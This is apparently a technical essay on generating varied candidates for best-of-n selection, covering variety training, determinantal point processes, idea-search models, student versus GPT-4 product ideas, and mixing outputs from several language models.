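The method can work badly with a small model. *Forty Shades of Blue* applied it to Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. On NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts, the quality score fell from 4.90 to 0.46, and the answers became slightly less varied. Success on GSM8K fell from 90.3% to 84.3%, though average accuracy over seven benchmarks hardly changed. In the blue test, 100 answers contained 16 different shades, compared with 18 from the original model. Even when the random choice works, the string adds no new options, so the candidates can only be as good as the list the model chooses from.

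### Training for variety

Anyone who can train the model can reward variety directly. *Forty Shades of Blue* does so with a method called MoDA. During training, the model receives six copies of each prompt, each with a different line, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A reward model scores the six responses for quality. Each response that passes a quality threshold also earns a reward for its distance from the most similar of the other five. Each prompt has its own threshold, set using five responses from the original model. Penalties discourage excessive length, changes of language and mentions of the role number. After training, the user can include the role lines to get six varied candidates or leave them out to get an ordinary answer.

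The results for Qwen3-8B depend on whether it reasons before answering.

| Measure | Reasoning off, before → after | Reasoning on, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score on NoveltyBench | 2.36 → 4.19 | 2.67 → 7.63 |
| Quality on NoveltyBench | 4.58 → 5.47 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Single-attempt success on GSM8K | 84.5% → 86.7% | 90.3% → 83.9% |
| Average over seven benchmarks | 62.9% → 73.2% | 75.8% → 76.8% |

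Quality and variety both improved with reasoning off. With reasoning on, variety nearly tripled, but quality on NoveltyBench fell by 31% and GSM8K success fell by 6.4 points. The GSM8K test did not include the role lines, so a user would see the lower success rate even when asking for a single ordinary answer.

Average quality can fall without making the best candidate worse. If the NoveltyBench score is an average over individual answers, and the answers' scores are roughly normal, the best of six independent answers lies about 1.27 standard deviations above that average. A rise of about 1.2 points in the standard deviation would therefore offset the 1.51-point fall in the average. The paper did not have a judge pick the best of the six, so the training's effect on the success of the selected answer is unknown.

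The quality threshold is essential, because accuracy with the role lines collapsed when the researchers rewarded variety alone. The role lines were also not enough without training, since the trained model's embedding distance was 77% higher than the original model's with the same lines.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) proposes restoring some layers of a post-trained model to their earlier weights, which takes less compute than training. On open-ended questions, the modified models gave more varied answers than the unmodified ones in all three model families tested, with little loss of precision, even when both used verbalized sampling. Like training, this method requires access to the model's weights.

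### Thinning a pool before judging

If generating a candidate costs a cent and having a judge read it carefully costs five dollars, a user can generate 100 candidates and pass only a few to the judge. Picking those few by a cheap quality score may leave the judge with several nearly identical candidates. A determinantal point process avoids this by favoring sets whose candidates are both good and different from one another.

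Suppose the judge has time to read two of three candidates. A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and C has nothing in common with either. A cheap scorer gives A a quality of 0.9, B 0.8 and C 0.5. For two candidates with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, the process uses the table

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | q₁ | s√(q₁q₂) |
| Second | s√(q₁q₂) | q₂ |

The determinant of this table is q₁q₂ − s²q₁q₂, or q₁q₂(1 − s²). The probability of choosing a pair is its determinant divided by the sum of the determinants of all the pairs.

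| Pair | q₁q₂ | 1 − s² | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 23% |
| A and C | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 41% |
| B and C | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 36% |

A and B have the two highest scores, but the most probable pair is A and C. C replaces B in that pair whenever C's quality is above 0.288, which is 36% of B's. The user can draw a set at random with these probabilities or take the most probable set. For large pools, a common shortcut is to start with the best single candidate and repeatedly add whichever one increases the determinant most. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* found that selection took negligible time compared with generating the pool.

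The process may discard the best candidate. Suppose A and B are two solutions to the earlier problem of counting multiples of 4 or 6. Both add 25 to 16, but only B then subtracts the 8 numbers counted twice. The texts are nearly the same, yet A's answer is 41 and B's is the correct 33. If C is also wrong, always taking the most probable pair discards the only correct solution. Drawing a pair according to the probabilities discards B 41% of the time, compared with 33% when picking two candidates uniformly at random.

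The losses can be large in practice too. For each of the ambiguous database questions, which had up to three valid readings, *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* generated 200 queries and kept three. The full pools contained at most 42% of the valid readings on average, and the three selected queries retained just over half of those. The paper measured only how many readings remained and did not use a judge to choose among them.

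When candidates have a final answer, grouping them by that answer before comparing their text would keep A and B apart. Reserving some places for the highest cheap scores, whatever the similarity, also offers some protection. Wang and colleagues give a bound on how often this fails, for a scorer whose errors are independent between candidates and have a typical size of σ. If a correct candidate's true score exceeds that of every wrong one by γ, the chance that it misses the top k of N is at most

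(N − 1)/k × e^(−γ²/4σ²)

For the top 10 of 100, the formula gives 0.12% if γ is six times σ and 18% if γ is four times σ. If γ is twice σ, it gives more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. These figures would be too optimistic for a scorer that consistently favours a certain style, because its errors would not be independent.

The earlier pilot test, which compares candidates picked for their spread with candidates picked at random, can measure this loss if it also includes the full pool. If the full pool covers 90% of tasks and the thinned set covers 75%, a perfect judge would lose 15 percentage points to the thinning. If ten ordinary draws cover 78%, judging them directly would use less compute and work better than generating 100 candidates and thinning them to ten.

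## Finding the best idea among many: people and language models

A company looking for a new product can't check its ideas against a test suite, as in programming, or a known answer, as in mathematics, but it needs only one very good idea and can discard the rest. Innovation researchers treated this as a search problem long before language models existed. Their model shows when a pool of ideas with lower average quality can still produce the best idea.

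### The search model

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) considers a searcher who can sample several sources, each with an unknown reward and a fee for discovering it. The best strategy gives each source a reservation price, which is the reward already in hand at which the expected improvement from sampling that source would equal the fee. The searcher samples the source with the highest reservation price first, then the next highest, and stops once the best reward so far exceeds every remaining reservation price.

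Suppose a consultant's proposal is always worth 50, while an inventor's is worth 100 one time in five and otherwise nothing. Either costs 5 to obtain. The consultant's reservation price is 45, since improving from 45 to 50 just covers the fee. The inventor's is 75, since a one-in-five chance of gaining 25 is also worth 5. The searcher should therefore ask the inventor first, even though the inventor's proposals are worth only 20 on average.

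Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, build on a simpler model that they credit to Dahan and Mendelson. In that model, each idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality, and the company keeps the best one. How good that idea is depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and the variance of their quality. Girotra and colleagues add a fourth factor, the group's ability to recognise its best idea.

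If ideas are independent and their quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of the best of n is the mean plus m_n standard deviations, by the earlier formula. The table below compares a careful source with two bolder ones, assuming the judge always finds the best idea.

| Number of ideas | Careful: mean 60, SD 5 | Very bold: mean 50, SD 12 | Slightly bold: mean 50, SD 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
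| 1 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 59.3 |
| 10 | 67.7 | 68.5 | 62.3 |
| 100 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 70.1 |
| 1,000 | 76.2 | 88.9 | 75.9 |

A bolder source is the better choice when m_n exceeds the gap in means divided by the gap in standard deviations. For the very bold source, that ratio is 10/7, or 1.43, which needs nine ideas. For the slightly bold source, it is 10/3, or 3.33, which needs about 1,400. A wider spread therefore makes up for a lower average only if it is wide enough for the number of ideas the company can collect and judge.

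The spread in the formula is variation in quality, whereas most studies of variety measure differences in content. Girotra and colleagues connect the two by arguing that ideas that meet a similar need or offer a similar solution are likely to be similar in quality. They expected people who think alone to explore more widely than people who think together, and so to produce ideas that vary more in quality.

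They tested this with 44 students, who proposed products in groups of four in two ways. In one, students worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, they worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. One panel rated the business value of the 443 ideas, and another rated how likely its members would be to buy each product. Starting alone led to about three times as many ideas, a slightly higher average rating and a better top five. But the researchers found no strong evidence that it widened the range of quality, so the better top ideas came from the larger number and higher average.

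### Student ideas and GPT-4 ideas

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared ideas from students and GPT-4. The task was to propose a physical product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The researchers randomly drew 200 ideas from those of 50 students who took a product design course in an American MBA programme in 2021, before language models were in wide use. In 2023, they collected another 200 from GPT-4, half with the students' instructions and half with a prompt that also included six successful ideas from earlier classes.

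College-age Americans recruited online then rated how likely they were to buy each product, on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to percentages. Each idea received about 20 ratings. A separate panel rated novelty, and the researchers measured how similar the ideas in each pool were by comparing their embeddings.

| Source | Ideas | Average purchase intent | Ideas in the top 40 | Average novelty | Average similarity |
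|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 200 | 40.4% | 5 | 40.6% | 0.221 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100 | 46.4% | 15 | 36.7% | 0.414 |
| GPT-4, six examples | 100 | 49.3% | 20 | 36.1% | 0.428 |

GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 ideas with the highest purchase intent and students supplied the other five, although GPT-4's ideas were much less varied. Better writing does not seem to explain GPT-4's lead. When a version of GPT-4 rewrote the student ideas in its own style, their purchase intent rose by only 0.9 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the gap in variety remained after a model rewrote all 400 ideas, so the students' ideas were more varied in substance as well as in wording.

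GPT-4's ideas were more alike in content, but the standard deviation of quality was about the same in all three pools. As in the experiment with student groups, more varied content did not come with the expected wider spread in quality. However, random error in the ratings adds to the spread in every pool and could hide a modest difference.

When two sources vary equally in quality, the one with the higher average has the advantage among the best ideas. GPT-4's average over both prompts was about 7.5 points above the students'. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 7 points in each pool, that gap is enough to put roughly seven GPT-4 ideas in the top tenth for every student idea. The best of 200 ideas is expected to be about 2.75 standard deviations above its pool's average, so the students' standard deviation would have to be 7.5/2.75, or 2.7 points, larger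 for their best idea to match GPT-4's best of 200.

The students explored areas that GPT-4 missed, but those areas contained few products that people wanted to buy. Student ideas that were farther from the nearest GPT-4 idea tended to have lower purchase intent. But the students and GPT-4 supplied the same number of ideas that were above the median in both novelty and purchase intent, so a company that wants both has less reason to prefer the model.

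The quality results come from one task, one class and a model released in March 2023, and purchase intent is only a forecast of sales. The difference in variety has broader support. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed three earlier studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the model's ideas were more alike than people's in every dataset, though by widely varying amounts.

### How soon a model repeats its ideas

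If a model's ideas are good on average and cost almost nothing, a company might ask for thousands. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tried this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. They asked for 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as reducing bias in language models or making them more accurate. Each prompt included the titles of all the earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

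They counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea on the topic. They chose this threshold after inspecting pairs by hand. About 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were distinct. Later batches added fewer and fewer distinct ideas, and the total levelled off.

The expected quality of the best idea falls by much less than 95%. If duplicates are equal in quality and the distinct ideas are independent and normally distributed, the best of 200 is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 4,000 is about 3.6. Repetition therefore reduced the possible gain by about a quarter. The more serious problem is that another 4,000 requests would have added almost nothing.

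The 5% figure also depends on the task and on how the researchers measured similarity. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024) used the same threshold of 0.8 but a different embedding model. They asked a version of GPT-4 for about 1,200 product ideas in one session, and 13.8% were repeats. Research proposals on a single topic share more vocabulary than a list of dormitory products does, so the two duplicate rates do not show which model was more inventive.

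Meincke and colleagues used the share of repeats to estimate how many distinct ideas each prompt could produce, since more repeats imply fewer distinct ideas. They estimated 3,700 for their basic prompt and 4,700 for a prompt that asked the model to revise its list. If every idea were equally likely, 1,200 draws from a stock of 4,700 would include about 12% repeats, which matches the 11.7% they observed. But models produce some ideas far more often than others. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from all the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times. These common ideas cause repeats to appear early, which makes the estimated stock too small.

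### Personas and chain-of-thought prompts

Meincke and colleagues compared 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for product ideas, running ten sessions of 100 ideas for each. Terwiesch and colleagues later tested other prompts on the same product task with GPT-4o. In the table below, diversity is one minus the average embedding similarity.

| Source or prompt | Diversity in 2024 study | Diversity in 2026 study |
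|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.757 | 0.773 |
| Plain request | 0.623 | 0.679 |
| "Steve Jobs" persona for every idea | 0.632 | not tested |
| Random personas, one per session | not tested | 0.757 |
| Random design constraints, one per session | not tested | 0.735 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.745 | 0.698 |
| Student's problem, model's solution | not tested | 0.739 |
| Each idea made bolder twice | not tested | 0.575 |
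| One idea per session | not tested | 0.452 |

The two persona results are compatible because the experiments used personas differently. Telling the model to be Steve Jobs for all 100 ideas shifts them in the same direction without making them more varied. In the 2026 experiment, each of 20 sessions had its own persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, so the sessions started from different needs. More eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the model's ideas farther from the students', but they still formed clusters.

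A chain-of-thought prompt has the model work in steps. Here, the model first lists short titles, then revises them to be bolder and more different, and finally writes the descriptions. This was by far the most effective prompt in 2024, but it helped only a little in 2026. One likely reason is that the 2024 chain-of-thought ideas came from a newer version of GPT-4 than the plain-request ideas, so the gain included any difference between the versions. Meincke and colleagues also removed the roughly 15% of runs in which the model decided that its titles needed no revision.

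Separate sessions with the same prompt gave the least varied pool in the table, since each session tended to produce the model's most likely ideas. Asking the model to make each idea bolder also reduced variety, because many of the revised products gained a scent.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, explain these results with two causes of repetition. First, all sessions draw on one model and so start in the same place, whereas each person starts from their own experience. Second, the early ideas in a session influence the later ones, which is called fixation. Different personas should help with the first problem and chain-of-thought prompts with the second.

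To test this, the researchers asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness products each. They used a language model to sort every idea by its area of fitness, the psychological need it met and its form, with 28 categories in all. Counting categories avoids a fault in embedding similarity, which was much higher for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope than for two versions of the advice to eat fruit. The table shows how many different combinations of the three labels each group produced, and how quickly an average participant or session reached new categories, up to a maximum of three per idea.

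| Group | Combinations, 99 participants or sessions | Combinations, 83 participants or sessions | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 196 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, plain request | 89 | 85 | 1.02 |
| Personas of fitness entrepreneurs | 164 | not reported | 0.99 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | not reported | 0.88 |
| Chain-of-thought | not reported | 152 | 1.35 |
| Ordinary personas with chain-of-thought | not reported | 240 | 1.07 |
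| People asked to revise their list | not reported | 184 | 1.04 |

Ordinary personas, drawn at random from a public dataset, made the sessions differ more from one another but narrowed each session. The chain-of-thought prompt widened the sessions again. Together, the personas and the prompt produced 240 combinations, 22% more than people did, which is the basis for the claim that a combination of prompts can exceed human diversity. People still covered all 28 individual categories, compared with 27 for the model, so the model's advantage came from combining familiar elements in more ways.

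The chain-of-thought prompt also asked for all ten ideas at once, while people and the other model sessions submitted them one at a time. When the researchers removed this difference, personas with chain-of-thought still gave the most varied ideas, but their lead over personas alone was smaller.

Newer models need this help at least as much. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, compared with 9 for ten plain GPT-4o sessions and 4 for ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Each idea is labeled with three categories, so the GPT-5.6 Sol sessions must have started with nearly the same product. The prompts ranked the same overall with this model, though ordinary personas had a smaller advantage over entrepreneurs.

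### More variety without a proven better winner

None of these prompting experiments shows that a more varied pool produced a better selected idea. Meincke and colleagues say future research needs to establish this. Terwiesch and colleagues collected purchase-intent ratings for the original 400 ideas and the rewritten student ideas, but they report only diversity for the later prompts. Deng and colleagues leave usefulness an open question. A subscription service that teaches balance outdoors as a form of self-expression would add a new combination to their count even if nobody would buy it.

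Under the search model, if a new prompt with random personas lowered average purchase intent by 3 points, the standard deviation of quality among 100 ideas would have to rise by 3/2.51, or about 1.2 points, to make up for the loss. The diversity scores cannot show whether the spread of quality rose that much, because in the one comparison that measured both content and quality, the pool with more varied content had about the same spread of quality and a lower average.

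Generating more ideas can also reach areas that a small pool misses. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea. As the model's pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of 0.52, slightly below the 0.55 between a wristband that charges phones and a belt with storage pockets, a pair that Meincke and colleagues give as an example. So the typical student idea probably had no close match even among 1,000 GPT-4o ideas, although Terwiesch and colleagues describe the result as approaching human-level coverage of the idea space.

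### Pools with both human and model ideas

The combined ratings of the 400 student and GPT-4 ideas are the most direct evidence in these studies on pools that mix human and model ideas. Adding the 200 student ideas to GPT-4's 200 raised the number of ideas in the top group from 35 to 40. The five extra ideas would benefit a company that already had the student ideas and could afford to have them judged.

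Replacing model ideas with student ideas would have had the opposite effect. At the observed rates, a pool of 100 student ideas and 100 GPT-4 ideas would contain about 20 ideas from the top group, while a pool of 200 GPT-4 ideas would contain 35. The mixed pool could still have the better winner, since the best idea of all could come from a student. None of these studies compared the winner selected from a mixed pool with the winner from a model-only pool of the same size.

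Cost makes replacement even less attractive. Terwiesch and colleagues cite estimates of tens to hundreds of dollars for each idea generated in a company, including meeting time and overheads, while another model idea costs almost nothing. To be worth its cost, a human idea has to add more than the many extra model ideas the same money would buy, although those extra ideas add less as the model repeats itself.

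People can also contribute a problem and leave the solution to the model. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 student ideas, asked for ten different solutions to the problem behind each, and kept one of the ten at random. The resulting pool was nearly as varied as the students' own. This method could combine the wider range of needs that people notice with the model's higher average quality, but the researchers did not have the solutions rated. Random personas gave a slightly more varied pool without any human ideas, so the case for involving people depends on whether the problems they notice lead to better products.

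## Mixing candidates from different models

A second model may supply candidates that the first would rarely produce, just as the students had product ideas that GPT-4 missed. But if the judge can read only a fixed number of candidates, each one from the second model replaces one from the first. Whether this helps depends on which tasks each model solves, which average success rates don't show.

### When a second model raises coverage

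Suppose tasks come in two equally common types. Model A solves type 1 tasks in 50% of attempts and type 2 tasks in 2%. At least one of ten draws almost always solves a type 1 task, but all ten fail on a type 2 task with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. Coverage over both types is therefore 59%. The table shows what happens if five of the ten draws come from another model.

| Source of the other five draws | Its success on type 1 | Its success on type 2 | Its average success | Coverage of the pool |
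|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A again | 50% | 2% | 26% | 59% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 72% |
| Model C | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 57% |

B and C are both far weaker than A on average, and C is slightly better than B. Yet mixing in B's draws raises coverage by 13 points, while mixing in C's lowers it. B helps because nearly all of A's failures are type 2 tasks, which B solves five times as often as A does. C is worse than A on both types, so replacing A's draws with C's lowers the chance of success on every task.

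The example follows the rule from the first section, that a draw from another model is worth more than A's next one if that model does better on the tasks A still fails. Write p_A and p_B for the two models' success rates on a task, and E for the average over tasks. Replacing the last of A's n draws with one from B raises coverage if

E[(1 − p_A)^(n−1) × (p_B − p_A)] > 0

The first factor is the chance that A's first n − 1 draws have all failed. In the example, after nine draws from A, a tenth draw adds 0.9 points of coverage if it comes from A, 4.2 if it comes from B and 0.4 if it comes from C.

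Iyengar gives a similar condition for moving a small share of a budget of N draws from A to B:

E[w ln(1 − p_B)] < E[w ln(1 − p_A)], where w = (1 − p_A)^N

The logarithms appear because the failure probabilities of independent attempts multiply. Both conditions assume that attempts at a given task are independent and that the judge recognises every correct candidate.

The tasks that A still fails change as the pool grows. With two or three candidates, A still fails many type 1 tasks, and replacing one of its draws with one from B lowers coverage. With four or more candidates, the same replacement raises coverage. A second model that doesn't help in a small trial can therefore help in a larger pool.

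Iyengar also proves that each further exchange helps less than the one before. In the example, coverage peaks at 74.5% with three draws from A and seven from B, then falls to 65% with ten from B. That is still higher than the 59% from A alone, although A's average success rate is more than twice B's.

If two models' success rates have the same distribution over tasks, an even mix of their candidates never has lower coverage than either model alone. The coverage is equal only if the two models have the same success rate on every task. Mixing in such a model therefore doesn't reduce best-of-n performance when the judge is perfect.

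Mixing is riskier when the judge is fallible. Replacing five of A's draws with B's raises coverage but cuts the average number of correct candidates in the pool of ten from 2.6 to 1.8, so a random pick would succeed 18% of the time instead of 26%. The mixed pool gives a higher success rate after selection only if the judge's chance of choosing a correct candidate when one exists stays above 82% of its value with A alone.

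### How often models fail together

Different models tend to fail on the same tasks, so each solves fewer of the other's hard tasks than it would if their failures were independent. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems from the repeated-sampling experiment. Their solve rates correlated at 0.80 across problems, and on 38 of the problems both models had solve rates below 5%.

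To predict the gain from mixing, Iyengar uses a Gaussian copula correlation. This puts each model's solve rates on a bell-curve scale that keeps the tasks in order of difficulty, then correlates the two models' positions on that scale. The correlation ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 for pairs of models on MATH and CodeContests, and was 0.83 for Llama and Gemma on MATH. Mixing those two gained 1.6 points. The predicted gain was 5 points when failures were assumed to be independent and 2.4 when the correlation was used. Over all the mixtures Iyengar examined, predictions that assumed independence were off by 2.8 points on average and by up to about 7, while predictions that used the correlation were off by 0.4 on average.

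Software agents, models that use tools to search and edit code, show a similar pattern. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were not resolved by any of 175 submitted systems, and 67 were resolved by fewer than 5% of the systems. Some of those issues may have faulty tests like those OpenAI's audit found. If a test rejects correct fixes, every system fails, and adding another model won't help.

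Models also tend to give the same wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, which had 71 models, and 42% on a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349. If models picked among the wrong options at random, these rates would be 33% and 13%.

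Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The figures also don't include how often both models fail on the same question. Two models might rarely fail together but always choose the same wrong option when they do. Such a pair would work well with a perfect judge but less well with a vote.

The researchers used a regression to find which features of a pair are associated with agreement on wrong answers. The figures below show the extra agreement associated with each feature, in percentage points, with the other features held fixed.

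| Feature of the pair | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same architecture | not available | +7.6 |
| Both one standard deviation above average in accuracy | +13.5 | +5.0 |

On Helm, high accuracy matters about six times as much as having the same developer. One possible reason is that the questions accurate models still miss have an especially tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key would have the same effect, because two models that both answered correctly would count as making the same mistake.

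Using models from different companies does not guarantee different errors either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### Averages and single winners

Some of the strongest evidence against mixing comes from experiments that average the models' answers. A bad answer always affects an average, but a perfect judge selecting one answer can ignore it. Suppose the true quantity is 1,000, model A's estimates are near 100,000 and model B's are near 1,000. The geometric mean of equal numbers of each is about 10,000, ten times too high. A perfect judge would instead pick one of B's estimates, which are almost right.

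In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested averaging on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions, and measured errors in powers of ten, so an answer 100 times too high has an error of 2. On any given question, answers from the same model behaved as if they were independent. Across all the questions, errors correlated at 0.906 between two answers from the same model and at 0.591 between answers from two different models.

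Thirty answers from one model have an effective sample size of 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers from thirty different models would have an effective sample size of only 1.65. In practice, combining thirty draws from one model reduced the error of a single draw by a median of 1.7%. Mixing models helps a little more, but all 15 models shared a bias. They overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million.

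Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave 6.6% less error than single-model teams of those same models. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five of the 15 models was significantly better than the best single-model team. Someone who wants an average and knows which model is best should therefore use that model alone.

The same correlations are more promising when a judge keeps only one answer. If the models have similar average errors and similar spreads, the typical gap between two answers to the same question is proportional to √(1 − ρ). The gap is therefore about twice as wide between answers from two different models as between two draws from one model. A mixed pool gives the judge more varied answers to choose from, but this helps only if some of them are closer to the truth. The experiment did not include a judge, so it does not show whether mixing would improve the best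 answer or the selected one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found even higher correlations in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The error was the stated probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the mean about the same. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasts have an effective sample size of 1.2.

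Spiro concludes that the three models act as a single oracle with some noise, but the correlation between their errors exaggerates how alike their misjudgments are. Forecasters' errors on a question are all measured against the same outcome, which is partly unpredictable. If each question were a fair coin toss and two forecasters misjudged the probability independently, with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would still correlate at 0.96. The models did all overestimate the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

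### More correct candidates, few more correct selections

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee et al., 2026) compared mixed and single-model pools of equal size on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, narrative reasoning and logic. The mixed pool had twelve reasoning traces (worked solutions with their answers), three from each of four small open models. Each single-model pool had twelve traces from one of those models.

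The researchers chose answers by majority vote and by their own method, also called Reasoning Consensus. In that method, a language model breaks each trace into steps and notes which steps support which. The method then merges equivalent steps from different traces and gives more weight to steps that appear in many traces and rest on well-supported premises. It returns the answer with the most support.

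| Pool of 12 traces | Coverage | Majority vote | Reasoning Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, three from each model | 93.6% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 84.6% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| Phi-4 | 86.8% | 68.3% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 87.0% | 57.6% | 58.1% |

Mixing raised coverage by 6.6 to 10.2 points, but it raised selected success by only 0.6 or 1.0 points over the best single model, depending on the selection method. These results come from one run, and a gain of 1.0 points is about 16 questions. With Reasoning Consensus, the mixed pool was significantly better than the Qwen and OLMo pools, but not significantly better than the Gemma and Phi-4 pools.

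When a pool contained a correct answer, the vote returned one 81% of the time for Gemma's pool and 74% of the time for the mixed pool. Of the single models, OLMo had the highest coverage but the lowest selected success, so coverage alone would be a poor way to choose a model for a vote.

Part of the gain in coverage may come just from disagreement, as with the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. The questions had few possible answers, only two in the tax-law benchmark, and a mixed pool probably includes all of them more often. However, correct traces from different models shared 28.5% of their steps, compared with 36.9% for correct traces from the same model. Different routes to the right answer can help a person check it, but voting counts only the final answers.

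On each of the seven benchmarks, at least one single-model vote beat the mixed pool's vote. Gemma was best on four, Phi-4 on two and Qwen on one. Using the best model for each benchmark would have given 71.8% overall, compared with 68.9% for the mixed pool. The 71.8% is somewhat too high, because it depends on choosing the models after seeing the results. But a user who can tell a tax question from a medical one may still gain more by sending each to a suitable model than by mixing. Mixing is more attractive for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the four single-model votes averaged only 64.8%.

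An early experiment with software agents reported a larger gain in success after selection. For *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected patches that different agents had submitted for the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. The agents had similar success rates but resolved different issues, possibly because they worked differently. OpenDevin, for example, tried to reproduce the bug and run its code before submitting a patch, while Moatless Tools and Agentless did not run code from the repository.

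The researchers' system, DEI, used a language model as the judge. For each patch, the judge received the issue, the relevant code, and the code before and after the change. It first explained the issue, the context, the location of the change and the patch itself, and checked for conflicts with other code. Then it scored the patch from 1 to 10, and the system submitted the patch with the highest score.

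In one group of open-source agents, the best member resolved 27.3% of the issues and the average member resolved 26.6%. For 54.3% of the issues, at least one agent in the group produced a correct patch. The patches that DEI selected from the group resolved 34.3%, which is 7 points, or about 21 issues, more than the best member. DEI chose a correct patch on 63% of the issues that had one, compared with 49% for a random pick.

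This experiment compared several attempts with one, so it does not separate the benefit of using different agents from that of extra attempts. Brown and colleagues found on the same benchmark that extra attempts alone can help a lot. A test of mixing itself would compare the mixed set with an equal number of patches from the best agent, using the same judge to choose from each. The result is also from 2024, so the size of the improvement is a poor guide to what current agents would gain.

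### Choosing a model for each request

Instead of mixing models on every task, a user can train a router, a small classifier that predicts which model will do best on each request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* did this with 18 open models and open-ended questions, such as how to remember a formula. Each model listed up to 50 answers. The score for a list was the total quality of its distinct answers, as a percentage of the highest possible total.

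On a test set of real chat questions, the best single model scored 23.8% and the router 26.3%. A perfect router would have scored 33.0%, so the trained router closed about a quarter of the gap. When the router picked two models and took half the answers from each, the score rose only slightly, to 26.7%.

Using a fixed pair of models did not reliably help. When the researchers took half the answers from each of the two models with the highest average scores, the pair scored 23.8% on the test set, the same as the best model alone. On a second set of questions, it scored 38.3%, compared with 38.6% for the single model. Two models that are both good on average may be good at the same requests.

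These scores rate whole lists of answers, so they do not show whether routing improves the selected one. The single model that scored best on the chat questions was one of the smallest, with about a billion parameters. Its lists averaged 42.6 distinct answers with a mean quality of 2.9, while a model picked at random for each question averaged 27.8 with a mean quality of 3.6. The small model scored best because it gave more distinct answers, so someone who wants one excellent answer might do better with another model.

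A router can also do poorly when the prompt differs from the kind it was trained on. The router trained on lists scored 14.8% when the researchers asked for one answer at a time, while the best single model scored 18.5% with that prompt. A router for best-of-n selection should therefore be trained with the prompt, pool size and judge that the user will have.

### Combining answers instead of choosing one

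The best-known result against mixing concerns Mixture-of-Agents, a method in which several models respond to a request and another model combines their responses into a new answer. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) replaced the different models with repeated samples from the single best one, a variant called Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to open-ended requests with a reference model's answers, Self-MoA beat a mixture of six models by 6.6 points.

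Their explanation is that quality mattered more than variety, and that adding weaker models lowered the average quality of the responses. They found mixing useful when the models were about equally good overall but had different strengths, as on a test that combined several subjects, with a different model specializing in each. Even then, mixing beat Self-MoA by less than a point.

This result applies only partly to best-of-n selection. A model that combines responses may copy a mistake from a weak one, even if another response is entirely correct. A judge that selects one response can leave the weak one out, but weak candidates still take up places in the pool and give a fallible judge more chances to choose wrongly. Combining can also produce an answer better than any of the responses that went into it, which selection cannot do.

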